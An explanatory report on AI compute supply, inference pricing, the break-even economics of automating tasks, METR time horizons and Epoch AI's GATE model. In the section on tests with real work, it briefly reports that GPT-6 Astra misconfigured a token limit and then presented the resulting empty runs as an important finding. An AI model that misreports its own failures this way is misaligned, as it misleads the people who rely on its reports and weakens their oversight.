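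The two methods produce different estimates for the same hardware. OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference, so 7 million workers is about 15 per H100 equivalent. At that ratio, the 130 million H100 equivalents that the projection above adds from 2025 through 2027 could support nearly 2 billion workers, compared with Li and Bye's 140 million to 700 million. Longer histories and larger models probably account for some of the gap. The earlier interval is wide enough that the two estimates do not contradict each other, but forecasters should treat any count of AI workers as uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

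### Who can use the chips?

Much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. The share is probably still below half when the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of that went to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's models for them.

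Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. AI developers also rent from rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. Renting lets a company with fast-growing revenue expand without waiting to build, if another company has spare chips.

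The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total, which they cannot do indefinitely. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled. If two companies together start with 20% of the total and keep up that advantage, they reach 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production. In spending data from late 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page still shows Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A forecaster who extends either rate into the 2030s is assuming that one company will take over nearly all the chips or that chip production will speed up dramatically.

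People can use open-weight models without a leading laboratory's permission. On Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Most users have to rent data-centre chips to run a large one, since the weights of Kimi K2.6, for example, take up 500 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of about 16 laptops with 32 gigabytes each. Smaller models run on ordinary computers. Epoch AI's supply figures cover only dedicated AI chips and so leave out this use, which means the total amount of AI in use is somewhat higher than they suggest.

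Countries differ in computing power even more than companies do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including chips China makes for itself. One of China's largest AI data centres, built by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smuggling narrows the gap only slightly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 H100s, roughly enough for another data centre the size of Huawei's.

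The location of chips restricts who can use them less than these shares imply, because a firm in Nairobi can send its requests to a data centre in Virginia. But the host country's government can cut off that access, and a firm that handles medical or military records may not be allowed to send them abroad.

### What could slow the supply

Memory is currently the tightest limit, so Li and Bye based their estimate on it. Agents add to the shortage because each running session's cache takes up memory.

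Electricity is a constraint that takes longer to ease. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state. A data centre typically draws about twice the power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects more than 10 in 2027. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so companies have already made most of the decisions that will determine supply in 2027 and much of 2028. Higher prices today cannot get those sites finished much sooner.

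Capital may be the hardest limit to get around. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, about 3% of US output. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings.

To keep the world's added compute growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving by 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that growth like this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically, and no other source of the money seems likely.

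### When does a lower price raise spending?

When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels some of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, so writers on AI often use the term "Jevons paradox" for a rebound larger than the original saving.

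The price elasticity of demand determines the size of the rebound. If it stays constant, then:

*use = constant × price^(−elasticity)*

*spending = price × use = constant × price^(1 − elasticity)*

If the elasticity is above one, the exponent in the second line is negative, so spending rises as the price falls. Spending falls if the elasticity is below one and stays the same if it is exactly one. The table shows the effect of a tenfold price fall if the seller passes on all savings. Each number is a multiple of its starting value.

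| Elasticity | Use | Spending | Compute needed if better software caused the whole fall | Compute needed if cheaper chips caused the whole fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 32 |

A fall in the price of AI frees chips if it comes from better software, but not if it comes from cheaper chips. Suppose a company reviews contracts with AI, and its price elasticity of demand for reviews is 0.5. If new software does each review with a tenth of the computing, the company will review about three times as many contracts on a third of the chips. This rebound in use cancels about a quarter of the 90% saving in compute. If the software stays the same and chips cost a tenth as much, the company will need about three times as many chips.

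In practice, the price of an answer falls both because the answer takes less computing and because computing gets cheaper. In Gundlach and colleagues' figures for science questions, the computing needed per answer falls 3.2-fold a year. If the price elasticity of demand were one, use would grow 5.3-fold a year, so the total compute needed would grow about 1.7-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. The elasticity would have to be about 1.3 for the response to price alone to occupy all the new chips.

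In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated a short-run elasticity just above one, using purchase records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. With an elasticity of 1.1, the calculation for science questions gives a doubling of compute use, which is less than the growth in chips. Spending would rise by only about 26% after a tenfold price fall.

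An estimate like this can be too high or too low. When one model becomes cheaper, some of its new customers come from rival models, which adds nothing to total use and makes the response to the price cut look too strong. Customers also take time to find new uses, so short-run data miss part of the response. A law firm that sees a price cut this month may run a few more searches now, and only next year redesign its work so that AI reads every document in a case.

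Agents are probably the clearest example of a new use of computing power. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and people for 1.4 trillion. Unlike someone chatting with a model, an agent isn't limited by how much a person can read in a day. But the fivefold ratio exaggerates the difference in useful work, because agents mostly reread text they have already processed, and sellers usually charge much less for that.

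Falling prices cannot explain all of this growth. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. With an elasticity near one, price cuts would leave that value roughly unchanged. The models had become good enough to do work that researchers previously did themselves, so researchers would probably have used them more even at a constant price.

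Comparing growth in use with the fall in price doesn't give a reliable estimate of elasticity, because better models and new products raised demand at the same time. The tenfold annual growth in tokens implies an elasticity of 0.9 using Epoch AI's 13-fold annual price fall, but 4.5 using Zhu's 40% fall. For a forecast, it is safer to use an elasticity of about one for existing uses and to model new uses separately, as tasks that become worthwhile once AI is good enough and cheap enough to do them.

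### When chips run short

So far the price has been the cause and use the effect. When chips are scarce, the price also has to rise until customers want no more than the chips can supply. If the elasticity is constant, the change in price is:

*price change = (growth in demand at the old price ÷ growth in supply)^(1 ÷ elasticity)*

Epoch AI's figures from May 2026 suggest that a shortage was close. Its researchers estimated demand at current prices at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, and supply at between 500 million and 20 billion. The low supply figure is for the long requests typical of agents. The demand estimate was based partly on evidence from heavy users. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month.

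If demand grew tenfold and supply 3.4-fold over a year, starting from a balanced market, the price per token would nearly triple with an elasticity of one and double with an elasticity of 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise more than eightfold, because customers who respond less to price need a larger increase before they cut back enough.

More efficient software relieves the shortage. If each job took a third of the computing, the supply of AI work would grow about tenfold, as fast as demand, and the price of a job would stay roughly constant despite the gain in efficiency. Scarcity can therefore slow or stop a fall in prices without any slowdown in technical progress. The example probably overstates this effect, because some of the tenfold growth in use was a response to falling prices and would fade if prices stopped falling.

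A shortage of computing power has already offset some of the savings from more efficient AI. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If software cuts the computing needed for a job to a third while rents rise 30%, the cost of the job falls to 43% of its former level instead of 33%. The price of a given level of AI performance still fell quickly, so efficiency gains have so far outweighed the shortage. The effect is likely to be stronger for customers who insist on the newest large models, because they cannot avoid high prices by switching to smaller ones.

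A glut is also possible, because companies order chips and buildings years before they know how much demand there will be. Li and Bye note that if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But selling 20% of their projected compute at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Duane McMullen, a reader, objected that current prices are a poor guide to revenue because prices have been halving every quarter.

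Prices could fall especially far if demand grew slowly and responded little to price. Suppose capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, demand at the old price only doubled, and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5. The price would have to fall about fivefold to keep all the chips in use. Customers would get 4.6 times as much AI work for 13% less in total, leaving the companies that built the data centres with less money to order the next round of chips.

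## When does it pay to hand a task to AI?

The price of running AI is only part of what an employer pays to have AI do a task. Someone usually has to check the result, reject the failures and deal with any mistakes that get through. The employer also has to connect the AI to the company's files and software. These other costs fall much more slowly than the price of running AI, so forecasters of automation have to track them separately.

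### The break-even condition

Suppose one attempt at a task costs *c* in inference and succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, AI needs 1/*p* of them on average to succeed, so the inference for one finished task costs *c*/*p*. The employer also pays *K* for checking and *I* for integration. If a share *q* of the accepted results contain an error that nobody noticed, and each such error costs *L*, the expected loss is *qL* per task. Using AI pays when all of this comes to less than *H*, the cost of having a person do the task:

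*c/p + K + I + qL < H*

The task breaks even when the two sides are equal.

Checking costs include the time spent on attempts the checker rejects. Integration is mostly a one-off expense, so its cost per task falls as the number of tasks grows. A $50,000 project adds $50 to each of 1,000 tasks, but 5 cents to each of a million. People make mistakes too, so *q* should count only the errors beyond those a person would have made.

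The term *c*/*p* is too low, because attempts at the same task are rarely independent. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, where paying for more attempts would achieve nothing.

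An employer can avoid this by giving AI one attempt and passing any failure to a person. If one check costs *k*, the expected cost is *c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*H*. If we ignore the costs of integration and unnoticed errors, this is cheaper than using a person from the start when *c* + *k* < *pH*. For example, if a person costs $60 and the model succeeds half the time, an attempt saves money on average if the inference and the check together cost less than $30.

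### When checking costs more than inference

In an invented example, an accountant who costs $60 an hour needs an hour to reconcile a set of accounts. An AI attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time. The accountant spends 20 minutes checking each attempt, which costs $20, and integration adds $5 per task. Two per cent of accepted results contain an extra, undetected error that costs the company $800, so the expected loss is $16 per accepted result.

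| Cost per finished task | Now | Inference ten times cheaper | Success rate rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $2.00 | $0.20 | $1.25 |
| Checking | $40.00 | $40.00 | $25.00 |
| Integration | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Unnoticed errors | $16.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Total | $63.00 | $61.20 | $47.25 |

A tenfold fall in the price of inference reduces the total cost by 3%, and the accountant is still cheaper. Even free inference would leave the total at $61. Raising the success rate to 80% makes AI the better choice because the accountant then checks fewer failures, so the company should be willing to pay for a higher success rate. A model that costs $5 an attempt and succeeds 80% of the time would bring the total to $52.25, well below that of the $1 model.

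Anything that makes checking easier has a similar effect. A programmer can often run automatic tests on new code, whereas a manager has to read a market analysis and may not learn for months whether it was right. Automatic checking also helps developers train better models, because reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Work that is easy to check therefore tends to have a higher *p* as well as a lower *K*, which is probably a large part of why programmers adopted AI so early.

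### How long until an expensive task breaks even?

For other tasks, inference is nearly the whole cost. Suppose AI can do a task for $600, all of it inference, and a person can do it for $60. If the price of inference falls at a steady rate, the wait is:

*years to break even = ln(AI cost ÷ human cost) ÷ annual fall in the log of the price*

The price has to fall tenfold for the task to break even. If it falls 13-fold a year, that takes about 11 months. If it falls about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logs), the central estimate in Zhu's index of posted prices, it takes about four and a half years. The statistical uncertainty in that index alone gives a range of 2.6 to 21 years.

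The slower rate is for the price per token at constant quality. The price per task may change at a different rate, because the number of tokens a task takes can also change. The 13-fold rate takes the number of tokens into account, but it averages over performance levels that AI reached at different times. Based on Epoch AI's figures for new and old levels, a task that AI has only just become able to do would break even in about seven months, and one that it could already do two years ago would take about a year and a half.

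Costs that do not fall, such as checking the AI's work, lengthen the wait. Suppose checking accounts for $50 of the $600. The cost of inference then has to fall from $550 to $10, a factor of 55, before AI matches the person's cost. That takes about 19 months at the 13-fold rate and nearly eight years at the slower one. If checking costs $60 or more, AI never becomes as cheap as the person, however far the cost of inference falls.

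### Technical and economic feasibility

Many early forecasts of automation covered only whether AI could do a task. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues (2024) also examined whether using it would save an employer money. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images. For each task, they estimated how accurate the system would have to be, what it would cost to build and run, and how much an employer would save in wages. They found that automation would save money on tasks that account for only 23% of the wages US businesses pay for vision tasks.

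Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. A camera could inspect the ingredients, but inspection takes only about 6% of a baker's time, so the bakery would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to develop and maintain. A large industrial bakery could spread the same expense over many more workers. They concluded that even if the cost of such systems fell 20% a year, automating vision tasks would take decades.

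General-purpose language models have weakened that conclusion. A small company can now rent a model by the token instead of building its own, so a low volume of work is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. But renting a capable model can still cost more than hiring someone. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models, is already too expensive for many tasks. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately excludes industries such as government and real estate, so good results on it would be weak evidence about the average job.

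Most newer evidence covers only one part of the break-even condition at a time. Price studies estimate *c*, and capability tests estimate *p*. Researchers know much less about the costs of checking, integration and mistakes in ordinary workplaces.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of what AI can do is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks. For most of the tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then has each model attempt each task six times and fits a curve of this form:

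*log-odds of success = β × (log of horizon − log of task length)*

When a task is exactly as long as the model's horizon, the right-hand side is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The coefficient β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

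Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since revised the doubling time to about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year at the old rate and about tenfold at the new one. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

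The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

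Long tasks are the weakest part of the data, because paying experts to do them is expensive. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January had measured human times. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original prediction, although the tasks had changed by then.

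The same proportional increase in AI's time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the log of the time people take. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid early growth in horizons.

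An employer cannot get the break-even point directly from a time horizon. A 50% success rate may be far too low where checking is expensive. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people who had never seen the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the project might finish in 30 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, which would reduce *H* to a quarter of what the benchmark implies.

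METR's November tests included some tasks that are harder to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research. It grades each result by the criteria it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models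 met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

An AI that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the labour, because the missing 35% may be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. *qL* is meant to count errors like this one, which a hurried reader could easily have accepted.

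A draft that fails the employee standard is still worth using if producing, checking and repairing it costs less than starting from scratch. The tests come from a single research organisation that sets its own standards, and a company with simpler work could get very different results. Epoch AI has already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that step.

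*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures OpenAI published from its own research teams, where agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. If success falls smoothly with task length, the 46% figure implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours on real research work, roughly a tenth of the longest horizon in METR's new tests.

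People can get more out of the same agents by directing them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A forecast that uses this longer task length should count the hours people spend defining the task and steering the agent as part of the cost.

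The gap between benchmarks and real work looks much larger when the standard is 80% reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, Naam's figures imply an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

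These ratios probably exaggerate how much worse the models are at real work. If more than a fifth of employees' requests of every length are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no model can reach 80% success at any length. Naam is also criticising extrapolations from other benchmarks, not METR's direct measurements. Even so, the internal data are closer to what an employer needs, because employees do make vague requests and someone has to deal with the results.

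Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, the same money would pay for nearly six more researchers. But the $23,000 reflects the prices outside customers pay, and a company with its own models and chips can run the agents for less. An AI company may therefore find it worthwhile to automate a task well before its customers do.

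### Use, replacement and jobs

Using AI for a task, replacing people on that task and reducing total employment are different outcomes, though forecasts often move straight from what AI can do to how many jobs will disappear. A translator who drafts with AI and takes on twice as many clients has not necessarily replaced anyone. An agency that uses AI instead of sending work to freelance translators has replaced people on those tasks. Even then, jobs are lost overall only if the economy ends up with fewer jobs than it would have had without AI. The freelancers may find other work, and lower prices may increase demand for translation.

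The survey evidence mainly covers use and partial replacement. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a poll of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI conducted with the polling company Ipsos. One in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor. The random error on that figure is about 2.4 percentage points either way, or somewhat more after weighting.

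This is direct evidence that AI has replaced people on some tasks, but not of how much work shifted to AI. If each of those workers had shifted one hour a week, the total would be only about 0.5% of all hours worked. The headline figure also combines colleagues, who may have spent the time on something else, with contractors, who are more likely to have lost income.

In *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The count also misses companies that respond to AI by hiring fewer people, which may be the more common way to reduce staff.

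US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Neither figure shows what would have happened without AI. Goldman Sachs thinks AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, but estimates that data centre construction has added 319,000 jobs relative to trend. That is more than all the layoffs attributed to AI, but the comparison is weak because the layoffs are a running total, while the construction figure is the number of extra jobs at one point in time. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the data centres are finished.

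The evidence so far supports job losses in some occupations but does not establish a large net loss across the economy. Hiring could also have fallen considerably without changing the layoff count.

### Will adoption be slow?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects adoption to take much longer than the progress of AI models would suggest. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to earlier technologies such as electricity. Researchers may discover a principle quickly, but others have to turn it into useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan accepts that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that a discontinuity such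 as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, could make the future unlike the past.

Checking, integration and unnoticed errors arguably cost more than inference, and their costs fall more slowly. A hospital that wants AI to read scans has to connect it to patient records, decide who is responsible for a missed tumour and retrain its staff. Suppose AI costs $100 a task, including $90 for these other costs, and a person costs $60. If the $90 falls by 10% a year, AI will take nearly four years to break even with the person, even if inference becomes free tomorrow.

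Several kinds of evidence count against a long delay. By August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, one in five workers had already given AI some of other people's work. Many could probably do so without waiting for their employer to redesign anything. Work can also shift to AI quickly once AI crosses the quality threshold, as it did with Epoch AI's charts. Hong and colleagues expect economic effects to grow as more tasks cross that threshold. Agents can also reduce integration costs, because much of integration is writing software, which is what they do best.

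AI companies are the clearest case of fast adoption. According to Newsroom America, a METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But these companies are unusually well placed to adopt AI because they employ people who understand the models, do a lot of work that software can check, and can tolerate many failed experiments. Narayanan acknowledges that the pressure to adapt has reached programmers and AI researchers first. Their experience is a good guide to software companies but not to hospitals, where a mistake can injure someone and regulators may have to approve the use of AI.

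The comparison with electricity is also weak because existing factories had to reorganise, whereas a new accounting firm can build its work around AI from the first day and compete with firms that have not changed. The new firm still has to pay for checking and mistakes, but it avoids much of the cost of reorganising. In industries that are easy to enter, adoption could therefore depend more on how fast new companies take customers from existing ones than on how fast existing ones change.

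## How does a model let compute, cost and automation drive one another?

GATE, a model Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates the cost of inference together with the growth of compute and automation, whereas a break-even calculation takes that cost as given. GATE's equations show where each assumption enters, so a reader can check which assumptions produce the results.

### The model that came before

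GATE's direct predecessor is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from automating it and could do so within a year.

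Davidson's answer is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do everything than AI that can do a fifth. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The speed is the growth rate of this product:

*effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent*

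| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple version, with human investment only | 8 |
| Fuller version, with human investment and more bottlenecks | 12 |
| Fuller version, with AI also speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 |

The feedback loop causes the fall from 12 years to 5, since the two versions otherwise share the same assumptions. The uncertainty is larger than that effect. In Epoch AI's simulations, the middle 80% of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

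Davidson's model takes the growth of human investment as an input, whether or not the extra spending would pay off. It therefore cannot show how cheaper chips or better prospects for automation would change how much people invest. GATE can show this because it makes investment respond to its expected benefits.

### Buying chips

The world economy in GATE starts out producing $110 trillion a year. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines.

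Chips cost more when the planner buys them faster, because suppliers have to expand. Let *x* be the chips bought in a year as a share of the existing stock. The default settings in *GATE* then give:

*cost per chip ÷ normal price = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x*

The 2 is roughly the number of years it takes to build a chip factory, and the exponent of 4 makes the cost climb steeply.

| Chips bought in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost per chip, as a multiple of the normal price |
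|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

About 30% of the chips wear out or become obsolete each year, so even keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the normal price. Doubling purchases from 100% to 200% of the stock increases the total cost almost eightfold.

These costs look too high. Buyers nearly tripled the real stock of AI chips in 2025 by adding the equivalent of about 13 million H100s. Under GATE's formula, they would have paid at least ten times the normal price, or about $4 trillion. Actual annual spending was only approaching $1 trillion in late 2026, even with data centres included.

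### Making each chip do more

Research raises the efficiency of hardware and software. GATE uses the same form of equation for both:

*growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × research spending^λ*

The constant θ makes the equation match the initial growth rate. The exponent λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending raises the growth rate by 10%. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With the defaults in Epoch AI's documentation, keeping the growth rate constant after each tenfold gain in efficiency requires research spending to rise 6.3-fold for software and about 1.6-fold for hardware.

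GATE also caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level and hardware efficiency at 100,000 times. Progress slows as efficiency rises toward these caps. When software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, it improves at half the rate the equation would otherwise give.

The starting growth rates are 70% a year for software and 27.5% for hardware, both slower than more recent estimates of about threefold for software and 49% for hardware. Epoch AI chose a cautious rate for software because progress towards automating every task is probably slower than progress on particular benchmarks.

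Chips and efficiency combine to give the stock of effective compute, *C*:

*yearly change in C = C × software growth rate − 0.3 × C + spending on chips × hardware efficiency × software efficiency*

Spending on chips here means what the chips would have cost at the normal price. Software gains therefore apply to every chip, while hardware gains apply only to new ones.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, had serious doubts about this part of the model. He argues in *Comments from Ryan* that its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. The model also doesn't separately account for the compute AI companies use for research experiments, which he thought was more than they used for training or useful inference.

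Epoch AI's defence is that money can pay for AI researchers as well as human ones. But in the equation, a dollar of research spending has the same effect however cheap AI researchers have become. Automation therefore speeds up research only by making the world richer, and because λ is low, a tenfold larger research budget speeds up research by just 38%. This makes Greenblatt's objection strong, especially since AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) concede that GATE cannot produce the scenario that worries many AI researchers, in which AI rapidly improves its own software while the rest of the economy changes little.

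### Training determines which tasks AI can do

GATE orders all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest to automate. AI can do about 10% of them at the start. By default, automating all of them takes 10^36.5 operations of effective training compute, a figure from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates based on the human brain and evolution. That is about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025.

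More compute has no effect on the share of tasks until it reaches about 10^30.6 operations. After that, each tenfold increase adds another 15% of all tasks, until none are left. Extra inference can make up for some of the missing training:

*capability = training compute × √(inference multiplier)*

The planner can use up to 100,000 times the minimum inference on a task. Using the maximum has the same effect on capability as a training run 316 times larger, and can raise the share of tasks AI can do by up to 38 percentage points.

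The compute needed for full automation is among the inputs that most affect the results, and GATE allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. The table keeps the other inputs at their defaults and uses an illustrative growth rate of tenfold a year for effective training compute.

| Compute needed for full automation | Growth in the largest training run before AI can do new tasks | Tasks added by each further tenfold increase | Years to full automation |
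|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 6-fold | 22% | 5 |
| 10^36.5 | 230-fold | 15% | 8 |
| 10^41 | 24,000-fold | 11% | 13 |

Another important input is the gap between the compute at which AI starts doing new tasks and the compute at which it can do everything. If the compute needed for full automation is held fixed, a narrower gap makes automation start later but then proceed much faster. Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for the size of this gap.

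Greenblatt asked whether including inference changes the results. It probably makes little difference to the timing of automation, but it matters much more for the cost of automated work. Without the extra inference, a user could get the same share of automated tasks by lowering the compute requirement 316-fold. That change is small compared with the existing uncertainty in the requirement, which is a factor of 100 million.

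GATE's single measure of effective compute also does not capture some obstacles. Good training data may run out, and *GATE* cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs larger than about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. At the default settings, even with the maximum inference and perfect software, full automation requires a run of about 10^30 physical operations, which is within that range.

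### Inference determines how much work AI does

Once AI can do a task, the planner decides how much compute to spend on it. GATE measures the result in "digital workers":

*digital workers on a task = inference compute for the task ÷ compute needed to match one person*

The minimum compute needed to match one person ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI based the lower figure on an early program that recognised written characters and the upper figure on estimates for the human brain. The requirements for all other tasks lie on a straight line between these two figures on a logarithmic scale.

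If a task needs a larger training run than anyone has done, the extra inference rises with the square of the shortfall. Consider the task that is 30% of the way along GATE's ordering. At 2025 software efficiency, the equations give these results for one H100 chip:

| Largest training run | Inference compared with the minimum | Digital workers per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Just large enough, with the most inference allowed | 100,000 times | 0.6 |
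| 10 times larger | 1,000 times | 60 |
| 100 times larger | 10 times | 6,000 |
| At least 316 times larger | The minimum | 60,000 |

Spending on training trades off against spending on inference. A larger training run makes every digital worker cheaper to run on difficult tasks, so it is worth paying for when there will be a lot of work to do. If there is only enough work for a few people, it is cheaper to run a smaller model for longer.

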